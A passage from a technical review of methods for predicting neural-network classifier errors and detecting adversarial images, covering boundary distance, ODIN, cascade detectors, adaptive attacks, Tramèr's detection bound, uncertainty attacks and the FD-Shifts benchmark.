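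Adversarial Distance had the highest average SDR on all three data sets. The evidence is clearest for the cat and dog images, because that network was only slightly overconfident and the other searches found errors at almost exactly the expected rate. Adversarial Distance found them at about four times the expected rate after 20 queries and more than twice the expected rate after 50. On the face images, the other searches also found errors at nearly twice the expected rate, because the switch to greyscale had made the network overconfident.

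The drop between 20 and 50 queries is steep. If the mean confidence were 0.9 throughout, the first 20 images would contain about 8 errors and the next 30 only a few more. The useful signal seems concentrated in the most extreme cases. Bennette and colleagues suggest starting with this search, then switching to a method that learns from the errors already found.

Checking the least confident predictions found more errors than Adversarial Distance did. Adversarial Distance chose images with about the same confidence as the random search did, but the network got more of them wrong. It is therefore better suited to finding surprising errors than to finding as many as possible.

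### Dogs with light fur

The first six errors the search found among the pets were dogs that the network had labelled as cats. These dogs generally had light fur or were on a light background. The training set contained no black cats, so the network had learned to associate light colours with cats.

Bennette and colleagues checked this with LIME, a tool that estimates which regions of an image contributed most to a prediction. In the images where LIME identified any regions, the light regions contributed most to the label "cat". In one photograph of a dog, the network seemed to rely on a light-coloured human hand. After a small perturbation, the label changed to "dog" and LIME now highlighted the dog's dark nose.

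They propose that such images are easy to flip because they contain evidence for both labels. The evidence for the wrong label is fragile, so a small change can weaken it enough for the evidence for the right label to decide the prediction. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a handful of pictures, and they already knew which bias to look for. Someone checking an unfamiliar network would have to notice what the errors had in common. Stock and Cissé did this in 2017 when they examined the images that needed the least perturbation and found that a classifier confidently labelled street lights against a blue sky as traffic lights.

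### Recent tests

Few published studies directly test whether boundary distance predicts errors on current networks. *RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) is one, though it mostly tests older convolutional networks. It defines distance as the largest change to any one pixel. Its main method computes a single gradient, shifts every pixel by the same amount in the direction that lowers confidence, and searches for the smallest shift that changes the label.

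A faster version uses the linear estimate, which divides each gap between logits by the rate at which the gap shrinks along that direction. (The paper's formula has the sign of the denominator reversed.) This version processed 825 images per second, compared with 952 for MSP, 60 for the main method and 6 for DeepFool, and ranked errors almost as well as the slower methods.

The table compares MSP with the main method on the same networks, which Yan and Weng had trained to place correctly classified images farther from the boundary and misclassified ones closer to it.

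| Data set and network | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, distance | AURC, MSP | AURC, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 0.937 | 0.959 | 0.0024 | 0.0016 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.941 | 0.948 | 0.0038 | 0.0036 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | 0.894 | 0.893 | 0.0411 | 0.0391 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.869 | 0.864 | 0.0692 | 0.0677 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.868 | 0.847 | 0.0650 | 0.0719 |

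Distance is better with ten classes but clearly worse with a thousand. On CIFAR-100, it has a slightly lower AUROC but a better AURC, which gives extra weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking. This suggests distance is most useful among confident predictions, where Bennette and colleagues applied it. In a separate check, Yan and Weng found that every score ranked errors less well when they kept only high-confidence predictions, but distance worsened the least.

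fDBD, which measures the distance to the boundary in feature space, was similarly uneven in Shin and Kim's tests.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested a related idea using six mild, non-adversarial changes to each image, including a two-degree rotation, a slight blur and JPEG compression. They scored each prediction by how often its label stayed the same and how little its confidence moved. On older convolutional networks, this score detected errors with an average AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.876 for MSP, and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, the share of unchanged labels was no better than guessing at detecting errors (0.508).

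Their explanation starts from an inequality. A label can flip only if:

gap between the top two logits ≤ √2 × ‖change in the logits‖

A prediction with a gap of 4 between its top two logits can't flip unless the logits move by at least 2.83. Since the gap can be computed from the original output, flips add information only if the logits of wrong predictions move more than those of right predictions with the same gap. Kalita and Singh grouped images by gap and found almost no such difference. Within the groups, the size of the movement distinguished wrong predictions from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.515, where 0.5 is chance.

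This result shows that a prediction's stability can easily look informative while mostly duplicating the information in the confidence score. It doesn't refute Bennette and colleagues, because a mild blur doesn't test the direction in which a prediction changes most easily. The mild changes did help predict errors when the images were noisy or under attack, because confidence was then misleading.

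They also found many predictions that were stable but wrong. On retinal scans, the older networks kept more than 90% of their labels under the changes but were right only about 63% of the time. One condition, drusen, made up 8% of the training scans and a quarter of the test scans. One network recognised drusen in only 12% of the test scans that showed it, and its wrong answers on the rest were as stable as any of its predictions. A search for easily flipped predictions would miss such errors.

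*Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2025) uses perturbations to predict language models' errors. The method takes the activations from which a model chooses each token (a word or part of one) and pushes them in the direction that makes that choice less likely. A small network then uses the distance at which the choice flips, along with many other measurements, to predict whether the answer is correct. On four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, its AUROC was on average about 6 points higher than the best earlier method's. This doesn't isolate the value of the flipping distance, because the network also receives the original probabilities and logits. Normally, a single linear layer computes the logits from these activations, so the flipping distance can be calculated from the logits and the layer's fixed weights.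 The distance therefore adds no new information, though it may present the existing information in a more useful form.

### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, push images the other way, towards higher confidence. Their method, ODIN, first divides the logits by a temperature, often 1,000. It then moves every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises S, the highest softmax probability:

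x̃ = x + ε sign(∇ log S(x))

The score is the value of S for the nudged image. To a first approximation, the nudge raises log S by ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient. Suppose two images both have S = 0.70, ε is 0.0012, and the sums are 50 and 200. The nudge raises log S by about 0.06 for the first image and 0.24 for the second, so their scores become about 0.74 and 0.89.

Liang and colleagues found that familiar images tend to have larger gradients than foreign ones with the same score, so the nudge separates the two groups. On one CIFAR-10 network, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, MSP also accepted 34.7% of cropped images from another collection, while ODIN accepted 4.3%. ODIN helped much less when the foreign images resembled the familiar ones. On a network trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes, it reduced the share of images accepted from the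 other 20 classes only from 84% to 81%.

Liang and colleagues used some of the foreign images to choose the temperature and ε, but a real user may not have such images. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) chooses ε without them.

All these results use outlier labels, and the nudge may not help to predict errors. If two images have the same confidence in a two-class problem, the one with the steeper gradient gains more from ODIN's nudge but lies closer to the estimated boundary. ODIN therefore gives it a higher score than the other image, whereas boundary distance gives it a lower one. A strong response to the nudge may suggest that an image is familiar when the test set includes foreign images, but that the prediction is fragile when every image is familiar.

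Yan and Weng tested how well ODIN detects errors. On a CIFAR-10 network with standard training, its AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.898 for MSP and 0.926 for boundary distance, but ODIN had the best AURC of the three. They had also used the same kind of input perturbation with MSP, so ODIN's advantage over MSP probably came from temperature scaling. On ImageNet, ODIN and MSP had identical results.

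### When an attack has already moved the image

Adversarial images can lie farther from the nearest decision boundary than natural images, even though an attacker has just pushed them across one, so a small distance doesn't reliably indicate tampering. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) attacked a CIFAR-10 network, then used DeepFool and a binary search to measure how far images lay from the nearest boundary. The average distance was 0.37 for the adversarial images and 0.27 for the natural ones.

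Many attacks keep changing an image after it crosses the decision boundary. On a straight line from each natural image to its adversarial version, the label changed on average 43% of the way, so more than half of the movement came after the image was already misclassified. Someone who checked the images nearest the boundary first would tend to reach natural images before adversarial ones. An attack such as DeepFool, which stops as soon as the label changes, would leave its images very close to the boundary and easy to find this way.

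This limits what boundary distance can detect, but it doesn't contradict Bennette and colleagues, who looked for errors on unattacked images. It also doesn't rule out Adversarial Distance as a sign of tampering, because Roth and colleagues didn't compare images with the same confidence. An attacked image may be far from the boundary but still closer than is usual for an image with such high confidence. Instead of measuring distance, Roth and colleagues' detector adds random noise to an image and checks whether the scores shift back towards another class.

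## Detecting inputs altered to fool the network, and testing the detector

Roth and colleagues' detector has to run the network again on noisy copies of an image. Li and Li had already built a detector that needs only the activations from a single pass. It was the main product of Li's grant, and they published it as a preprint in 2016 and at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2017.

### Altered images at layer 14

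Li and Li began by comparing normal and adversarial images at layer 14 of a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. This is the network's first fully connected layer, and it computes about 4,000 activations per image. They ran 50,000 normal validation images and 4,000 adversarial images, made by Szegedy and colleagues' method, through the network. They used PCA to find the directions in which the activations vary most, and scaled each direction by the normal images' standard deviation along it.

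When plotted along the first two directions, the altered images looked like normal ones but sat nearer the centre. Li and Li found more differences when they examined all the directions. Along roughly the first 500 to 700, which carry most of the information about the image, the altered images varied less than normal ones. Along the last 1,000 to 1,500, they varied more, and some lay five or ten standard deviations from the mean. Normal images almost never lie that far out. Their values in these last directions follow a bell curve, probably because each is a sum of many nearly independent numbers.

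The weaker signal along the early directions fits Li and Li's finding that altered images had lower logits than normal ones but higher confidence. Suppose a normal photograph's two highest logits are 22 and 20, and an altered one's are 14 and 9. Ignoring the other classes, softmax gives the top label 88% for the normal photograph and 99% for the altered one.

Li and Li abandoned a classifier that used the late directions, although it separated altered images from normal ones with about 99% accuracy. Those directions contribute almost nothing to the network's answer, so an adversary who knew about the detector could erase the traces of the alteration there and still make the network give the wrong label. This was a good reason to drop the classifier, and any replacement should be checked for the same weakness.

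### Many samples from one image

The damping along the early directions shows up only across thousands of images, and a single altered image looks much like a normal one. Li and Li addressed this by treating one image as a collection of samples. A convolutional layer with K filters computes K numbers at every position in the image, so an output of 50 by 50 positions provides 2,500 samples.

For each filter, they recorded the smallest and largest response and the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They also applied PCA to the K responses and recorded the average size of the projection on each direction k over the n positions:

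x_k = (1/n) Σ_p |w_k · (z_p − e)| / s_k

Here z_p is the list of responses at position p, e is the mean for normal images, w_k is the direction, and s_k is the standard deviation for normal images along that direction. This gives six numbers per filter, or 384 for a layer with 64 filters.

The statistics from any one layer made a weak detector. Depending on the layer, accuracy ranged from 57.5% to 79.0% on AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers, and from 71.2% to 84.1% on VGG-16. Li and Li therefore combined the layers in a cascade, an arrangement taken from face detection. The first stage is a small classifier that uses the statistics from the first convolutional layer. Images it classifies as normal leave the cascade. The rest go to a second stage, which adds the statistics from the second layer, and so on. An image counts as altered only if no stage classifies it as normal.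 On VGG-16, the first stage cleared more than 80% of normal images without clearing any altered ones.

The error rates of the stages multiply:

F = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

T = t₁ × t₂ × … × t_m

f_i is the share of normal images reaching stage i that the stage passes on as suspicious, and t_i is the same share for altered images. F is the false alarm rate of the whole cascade, and T is the share of altered images it catches. Li and Li set the thresholds to keep 97% of altered images on AlexNet and 98% on VGG-16. With five stages that each keep 97%, T is 0.97⁵, or 86%. If each stage also passes on 60% of the normal images it receives, which would make it a poor detector by itself, F is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The cascade misses an altered image if any one stage clears it, so with nine stages at 98%, it misses 17% of them.

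### What the cascade caught

Li and Li trained the cascade on 2,000 altered images and 45,000 normal ones. They tested it on 5,000 other normal images and 2,000 other altered images whose originals had not appeared in training. AUROC here measures how well the cascade separates altered images from normal ones.

| Network | Kind of altered image | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | small changes, as in training | 83.4% | 0.907 |
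| VGG-16 | small changes, as in training | 90.7% | not given |
| AlexNet | evolved images, not in training | 97.3% | 0.982 |

The two figures of 90.7 are different measures on different networks. On AlexNet, the cascade's AUROC was more than 9 points higher than that of OpenMax, a method that adds an "unknown" option to the network's output.

A genetic algorithm produces the evolved images by repeatedly modifying pictures and keeping those the network labels confidently. People see no object in them. The cascade had trained only on small changes to photographs, so this was a fair test on an unfamiliar kind of image. But it was an easy test, because evolved images differ so much from photographs that the difference is obvious in the first layer's average statistics. The result suggests that the cascade detects unnatural images in general, but it is weak evidence about whether it detects other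 subtle changes. Li and Li also report an AUROC above 0.90 for images altered with DeepFool on a third network, ResNet-50, but there they had trained the cascade on DeepFool images.

Marquart, writing for the funder in February 2017, reports an earlier and higher detection accuracy, above 96%. In the final paper, only the result on evolved images is that high. Marquart adds that the method can catch 90% of adversarial images with a false positive rate below 10%. If altered images were rare, though, most of the detector's alarms could be false. For example, if 100 of every 100,000 images were altered, a detector with rates of exactly 90% and 10% would catch 90 of them and raise 9,990 false alarms.

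Li and Li also tried to undo the alterations by replacing each pixel of a detected image with the average of the 3-by-3 block around it, expecting the small positive and negative changes to cancel out. Top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose right label is among the network's five highest-scoring ones, rose from almost zero to 73.0%, compared with 86.5% for the unaltered originals. A 5-by-5 block reached 68.0%, and an earlier method based on cropping reached 82.6%. Averaging therefore removed much of the effect of these alterations, but nobody had designed them to withstand it.

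The study did not test whether the same statistics predict ordinary mistakes, which the grant also covered, so the cascade's value as an error predictor is unknown. The normal images in the test were a random sample, so they included photographs that the network had misclassified. For such photographs, Li and Li's rule for abstaining falls back on softmax probabilities. It would have taken little work to divide the normal images into right and wrong predictions and compute the AUROC of the cascade's score.

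### An adversary who knows about the detector

Like the designers of Introspection-Net, Li and Li tested their detector on images altered by attacks that did not take it into account. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, consider this kind of test the bare minimum. They ask anyone who proposes a defence to begin with a threat model, which states the adversary's goals and knowledge and how far the adversary may change an input. Without a threat model, the claim that the defence works is either impossible to refute or easy to refute by changing the image beyond recognition.

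They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography, and assume that the adversary knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a new random number for each input, but it must be easy to replace and impossible to work out by querying the system, so the design itself cannot be the secret. The designers must try as hard as they can to defeat their own defence within the stated limits, because a claim of robustness covers every possible attack and a single successful one refutes it.

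Testing with worst-case inputs matters even where no attacker is likely. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but a determined search for the worst case can find it. If a strong search finds no failure, that is good evidence that random inputs won't cause one either.

Many detectors of that period failed once other researchers designed inputs to evade them. Recent papers usually include such a test. *GraphRectify* (2026), which moves detectors from one network to another, uses attacks that target the classifier and the detector together. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates three tests. The first trains and tests the detector on the same attack, the second trains it on one attack and tests it on four others, and the third uses an adversary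 who takes the detector into account. Li and Li's evolved images are a test of the second kind. A detector can do well on the second test and still fail the third, because the unfamiliar attacks in the second weren't designed to evade it.

Li and Li considered an adversary who knows about the detector, but they offered an argument rather than an experiment. Most attacks follow gradients, and Li and Li say that their statistics have no usable ones, so an adversary would have to search without them. The best gradient-free method they tried could handle several hundred variables, but a VGG-16 input has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. The genetic algorithm could handle more, but its images were the easiest to detect.

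The argument's premise is doubtful. Many of the statistics are maxima and percentiles, but networks like VGG-16 also have layers that take maxima, and training passes gradients through them without difficulty. The more serious problem is that a missing gradient makes bad inputs harder to find by one method of search but does not reduce their number. Carlini and colleagues describe this as a typical way for an evaluation to mislead. The standard attack fails and the designers conclude that the defence works, although just as many inputs would still defeat it. Gradient-free search was also more promising than Li and Li thought. The Boundary Attack, which Bennette and colleagues used to look for confident errors, needs only the predicted labels.

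### Detection at one distance, classification at half of it

Researchers often turned to detection because it seemed easier than classifying altered images correctly. Tramèr (2021) proves a limit on how much easier detection can be in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*.

In the proof, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on an image x up to distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the right label or rejects. Distance can be any measure that obeys the triangle inequality, such as the largest change to a single pixel. Given such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to ε/2. For an input x̂ that someone may have altered, it works as follows:

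1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that input.
3. If there is none, output a random label.

Suppose an adversary has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. The search will find an input, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. If the search finds a different input x′, then x′ is within ε of x, because both are at most ε/2 from x̂. The detector must either correctly label or reject every input within ε of x, and it didn't reject x′, so the label it gave x′ is correct.

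Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because the result is neither 000 nor 111. The receiver can correct only one, by choosing whichever of the two is closer to the result.

The classifier is far too slow to use, since the search in step 2 is intractable for a deep network. But it needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and nobody knows how to turn extra computing time into robustness. The evidence suggests that robust classifiers lack data rather than computing time. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on adversarial examples already reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images but fail on new images. Tramèr therefore concludes that a claim to detect attacks at ε should surprise a reader as much as a claim to classify them correctly at ε/2.

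Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. For example, the results for Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10 implied a robust accuracy of at least 81% at a distance where the best classifier reached 59%. Roth and colleagues' detector passed, because its implied robust accuracy was 66% and the best classifier reached 79%. Raghuram and colleagues (2021) allowed changes to handwritten digits that were larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest example of a different digit. No detector can be robust at that distance, so the attack they used must have been weak.

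A detector that fails the check isn't necessarily broken, since it might be a real breakthrough. But none of the papers claimed a breakthrough, and Tramèr thinks it more likely that they used weak or fixed attacks. This is somewhat unfair, because several papers reported only that they caught certain attacks, and Tramèr reads those results as claims about all attacks. Li and Li's cascade is not among the 14, and the check would be hard to apply to it because their method of altering images penalises large changes but sets no limit, so there is no ε to halve.

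Detection can still be robust at twice the distance that classification can. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at ε, which rejects any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. Results with mathematical guarantees closely match this factor of two. On CIFAR-10, one method guarantees 39% accuracy for pixel changes of up to 4/255 of the brightness range, and a different method that can reject inputs guarantees 37% for changes of up to 8/255.

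The definition doesn't penalize rejecting an altered image. But an adversary who can't cause a wrong answer might settle for causing thousands of rejections, each of which somebody has to handle. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) therefore adds a penalty for rejection that depends on how much the image has changed. A designer can make the penalty large for slight changes and small for big ones.

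The theorem also applies to any error predictor with a threshold, because such a predictor is a classifier that can reject inputs, and the proof doesn't require the detector to look for tampering. A confidence score that stayed low for every wrong answer an attacker could cause would amount to solving robust classification.

### Confidence scores under attack

For some years, researchers hoped that Bayesian neural networks would provide such a score. These networks have a probability distribution over their weights instead of one fixed set. Sampling several sets of weights gives several predictions, and their disagreement serves as a score, as with Monte Carlo dropout. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) checked the published code behind claims that this protects against attacks. They found programming errors, and the apparent protection vanished when they fixed them.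 They then trained Bayesian networks by four methods on images of digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 objects. The uncertainty score failed to detect adversarial images even when the attack targeted only the label. One of the four methods, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, is the closest available approximation to exact Bayesian calculation for a network, so crude approximation probably doesn't explain the failure.

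Adversarial training has a better record. At each step, it searches for the small change to each training image that most raises the network's loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) asked whether networks trained this way to keep their labels stable under attack also keep their uncertainty estimates stable.

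They took 23 such networks from RobustBench, a public collection, 15 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for ImageNet. They attacked 8,000 test images from each data set twice, once to push the entropy of the output as low as possible and once to push it as high as possible. Every pixel could change by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The gap between the two results is the uncertainty span:

span = H(most uncertain output reached) − H(most confident output reached)

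Entropy can range from 0 to ln 10 = 2.30 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and from 0 to ln 1000 = 6.91 on ImageNet, which has a thousand. Leaving out one network, the average span was between 0.34 and 0.92 on CIFAR-10 and between 1.35 and 2.27 on ImageNet. An attacker could therefore move the score across 15% to 40% of its range on CIFAR-10 and 20% to 33% on ImageNet. Ledda and colleagues consider this robust compared with undefended networks, but they base the comparison on their own earlier work and included no undefended networks in this experiment.

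The network left out had the smallest span, 0.15. Ledda and colleagues mark this result as unreliable because the network's design is known to obstruct gradients, and their attack relied on gradients. Li and Li's argument has the same problem.

They also explain why adversarially trained networks tend to be underconfident. Take two classes, let z be the true probability of the first, and let β be the amount by which an attacker can shift the network's output. Under some simplifying assumptions, the output that minimises the loss under attack is:

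α = z − β(2z − 1)

If z is 0.9 and β is 0.1, the best output is 0.82. The experiment is consistent with this, since nearly all the networks were less confident than they were accurate before any attack. An attacker can therefore raise their confidence somewhat before it exceeds their accuracy. After the attack that raised confidence, 10 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks were still not overconfident, but half of the ImageNet networks were. In the worst of these, confidence exceeded accuracy by 28 points.

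A small span shows only a limited kind of reliability, because a network that was completely uncertain about every input would have a span of zero. The network with the smallest trustworthy span on CIFAR-10 was one of the most uncertain to begin with. The span also doesn't show whether wrong answers still score below right ones.

Ledda and colleagues came closer to that question with six of the networks, though they used outlier labels. They mixed CIFAR-10 test images with 800 images of new classes and altered the new-class images to look familiar. Before the attack, entropy separated the two groups with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.84. With changes of up to 8/255, the AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five of the networks. The sixth would have been chosen for its performance on unaltered images, but its AUROC fell from 0.840 to 0.348, which is worse than guessing.

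In a later study that uses failure labels, *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) trained networks with six existing adversarial training methods and their own, EV-AT, and scored them with AUGRC. EV-AT trains the network to output an amount of evidence for each class and penalises any change in that evidence under attack. They attacked the networks with AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks, at 8/255. The table gives their results for three of the methods on CIFAR-10. The AUROC columns are approximate values calculated with Traub and colleagues' formula, not results from the study.

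| Training method | Accuracy, clean → attacked | AUGRC, clean → attacked | AUROC, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.1% → 51.6% | 0.028 → 0.123 | 0.87 → 0.98 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% → 56.2% | 0.035 → 0.113 | 0.81 → 0.93 |
| EV-AT | 88.2% → 55.4% | 0.022 → 0.107 | 0.86 → 0.97 |

The table supports Sournac and colleagues' conclusion that higher accuracy under attack does not guarantee a better ranking. IKL-AT is more accurate under attack than standard adversarial training but ranks its errors less well. Under attack, the ranking improves, and AUGRC gets worse because there are about three to four times as many errors. This is evidence against their claim that uncertainty no longer separates right predictions from wrong ones under attack. By the same calculation, EV-AT's lead over standard adversarial training comes from accuracy.

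The improvement is less reassuring than it looks, because the attack doesn't take the confidence threshold into account. AutoAttack is designed to change the label, not to make the network confident in the wrong one. It succeeds most easily on images that were already near the decision boundary, and may leave them just across it, where confidence is low. The images whose labels it fails to change are the ones the network was sure about, so a confidence threshold works very well against this attack.

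Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, tested the other kind of attacker. They attacked several detectors on a CIFAR-10 classifier with ordinary training, using each detector's own score and changing pixels by up to 8/255. They also checked that nearly all the attacks changed the label and that none exceeded the limit, so that a detector would not look strong only because the attack was weak. Each detector used a threshold meant to reject about 5% of unaltered images.

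| Detector | AUROC | Altered images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.03 | 99.4% |
| Energy score | 0.02 | 99.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance (simplified) | 0.01 | 100% |
| Small classifier on activations | 0.03 | 98.0% |
| Verifier | 0.79 | 57.2% |

An AUROC near zero means the altered images looked more normal to the detector than almost all the unaltered ones. Of the detectors in the table, the small classifier on activations is the most similar to Li and Li's cascade, although it uses different statistics and a single stage.

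The verifier is Vashagh and Razavi-Far's own method. It starts as a copy of the classifier and then trains on images altered to fool both networks, learning to give them their original labels. Its score is the probability it assigns to the label the classifier chose. In a comparison without training against informed attacks, the AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.01. The classifier is right on about 93% of images, and the verifier rejects about 43% of successful alterations, so the pair is robust on roughly 40% of images at best. The results also pass Tramèr's check, because 40% is well below the 79% that Tramèr gives for the best classifier at half the distance.

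The protection depends on how the attacker measures a change. When the limit applied to the total size of the change instead of the largest change to any pixel, the verifier accepted 95.6% of altered CIFAR-10 images. It accepted 37.6% of altered images from STL-10, another set of photographs. Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't explain the difference.

They altered only images that the classifier had labelled correctly and did not measure how well the verifier catches ordinary mistakes. It may catch them poorly, because on unaltered CIFAR-10 images the verifier is right 85.7% of the time and the classifier about 93%. When the two disagree about an unaltered image, the verifier is wrong more often than the classifier.

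## Testing the error predictor on unfamiliar inputs

An input can be unfamiliar without anyone having tampered with it, for example when a lens gets dirty, a hospital buys a new scanner, or a wildlife camera photographs a species that was missing from the training images. MSP is hard to beat as an error predictor on ordinary test images, but it is not guaranteed to be low on unfamiliar ones. For one large family of networks, it provably does not stay low when the input is extreme enough.

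### Confidence far from the training data

Most convolutional image classifiers are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that multiplying almost any input to a ReLU network by a large enough number brings the network's confidence as close to 100% as you like.

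The proof multiplies the input x by a growing factor α. As long as no unit switches on or off, every logit is a linear function of the input. The network therefore divides the input space into flat-sided regions, each with its own linear formula. There are finitely many regions, and because they are convex, a straight line that leaves one never returns to it. As α grows, αx moves along a straight line, so it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate.

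Suppose that in this last region a two-class network has the logits:

cat = 3α + 1

dog = 2α + 4

The cat logit leads the dog logit by α − 3. At α = 1 the network predicts dog with 88% confidence, and at α = 3 the classes are tied. At α = 6 it predicts cat with 95% confidence, and at α = 13 with 99.995%. As α increases, the class whose logit rises fastest always ends up with the highest logit, and its lead grows without limit. The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical weights in any region's formula, which is very likely true of any normally trained network.

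Temperature scaling only makes the confidence rise more slowly as α grows. With a temperature of 10, the confidence in "cat" reaches 95% at α = 33 instead of α = 6. A threshold on the maximum softmax probability (MSP) doesn't help either, because the confidence eventually passes any threshold below 100%.

ReLU networks assign high confidence to inputs far from the training data because of how they extrapolate, but not every classifier does this. In a radial basis function network, each class score is a weighted sum of bump-shaped functions centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, these functions fade to zero, so softmax gives every class nearly the same probability.

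The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel brightness has a maximum. To measure how much this matters, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a digit classifier, 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network and 28.1 for a network that reads house numbers. When they clipped scaled noise images back to the allowed range, each network still had more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of them. Scaling uniform noise by 8.1 and clipping it sets about 88% of the pixel values to full brightness, so the result resembles a badly overexposed photograph.

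They also tried a remedy during training. It alters noise images to raise the network's confidence, then trains the network to give every class the same probability on them. On CIFAR-10 this didn't harm accuracy, and average confidence on house numbers fell from 80% to 26%. But average confidence stayed at 76% on photographs from CIFAR-100, whose classes weren't in the training data. Training on noise evidently taught the network little about photographs of other objects. The remedy raised the median scaling factor from 8.1 to 45.3, but no training of this kind can make the factor infinite, because the network still uses ReLUs.

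### Four kinds of shift

Most unfamiliar inputs are much closer to the training data than scaled-up noise, and the theorem doesn't cover them. Researchers have to test them, and the result depends on which kind of shift they choose. Jaeger and colleagues distinguish four, which their imaginary ape-or-bear classifier can illustrate:

| Shift | Example | Is the right label on the list? |
|---|---|---|
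| Corruption | a blurred photograph of an ape | yes |
| Unseen sub-class | a breed of ape missing from training | yes |
| Near new class | a meerkat | no |
| Far new class | a house number | no |

The first two are forms of covariate shift, and the last two are forms of new-class shift. A score that simply falls as inputs become less familiar can do well on new classes but still reject many correct answers on blurred images of apes.

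Before this study, tests of error predictors mostly used ordinary test images, and tests of OOD detectors used new classes. Jaeger and colleagues tested methods from both fields on all four shifts in a benchmark called FD-Shifts. They trained classifiers on six datasets: wildlife-camera photographs, tissue slides, a version of ImageNet with 13 broad categories, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers. To test unseen sub-classes, they held out some kinds of object within a known category. They also included the wildlife and tissue tests in this group, with shifted images from other cameras and another hospital. For some tests of near new classes, they left classes out of training, such as 40% of the animal classes.

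### The FD-Shifts results

The methods included MSP, entropy and the maximum logit, each with and without averaging over dropout runs, as well as ConfidNet and the Mahalanobis distance. Two others change how the classifier is trained. One of them, Deep Gamblers, gives the network an extra option to abstain from predicting.

The table gives some of the results for convolutional networks, measured as AURC in thousandths, where lower is better. The figures are comparable only within a row, because the share of images the network gets wrong differs greatly between rows.

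| Test | MSP | MSP averaged over dropout | Maximum logit | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, familiar | 62.3 | 52.6 | 90.2 | 143 |
| Wildlife, other cameras | 69.5 | 65.9 | 87.8 | 144 |
| Wildlife, near new classes | 217 | 180 | 240 | 214 |
| Tissue slides, other hospital | 143 | 151 | 143 | 132 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 289 | 269 | 312 | 290 |
| CIFAR-100, near new classes | 312 | 311 | 318 | 321 |
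| CIFAR-100, far new classes (small ImageNet photographs) | 321 | 318 | 270 | 285 |
| CIFAR-100, far new classes (house numbers) | 533 | 546 | 544 | 552 |

Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no published method consistently beat the softmax baseline (MSP) across the range of tests. ConfidNet, for example, had slightly beaten MSP in its designers' own tests, but it did much worse on wildlife photographs, even without any distribution shift. Averaged over all thresholds, 14.3% of the answers it accepted on those photographs were wrong, compared with 6.2% for MSP. ConfidNet did beat MSP on tissue slides.

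The winning baseline also covers two methods, plain MSP and MSP averaged over dropout runs, and which one is better varies. Averaging helped in most rows of the table. With a vision transformer, however, it worsened the AURC from 62.5 to 304 on slides from the other hospital.

The maximum logit and the Mahalanobis distance come from work on OOD detection, and Jaeger and colleagues found that such methods did best only on far new classes. The last two rows show that even there the lead wasn't reliable. In their vision transformer results, though, the Mahalanobis distance did somewhat better than their summary suggests. It beat MSP on near new classes for CIFAR-100 (219 against 238) and for house numbers (124 against 147). But it did much worse than MSP on unseen sub-classes of CIFAR-100 (158 against 70) and on familiar wildlife (188 against 86), so it is a poor substitute for MSP unless new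 classes are the main concern.

### What later tests changed

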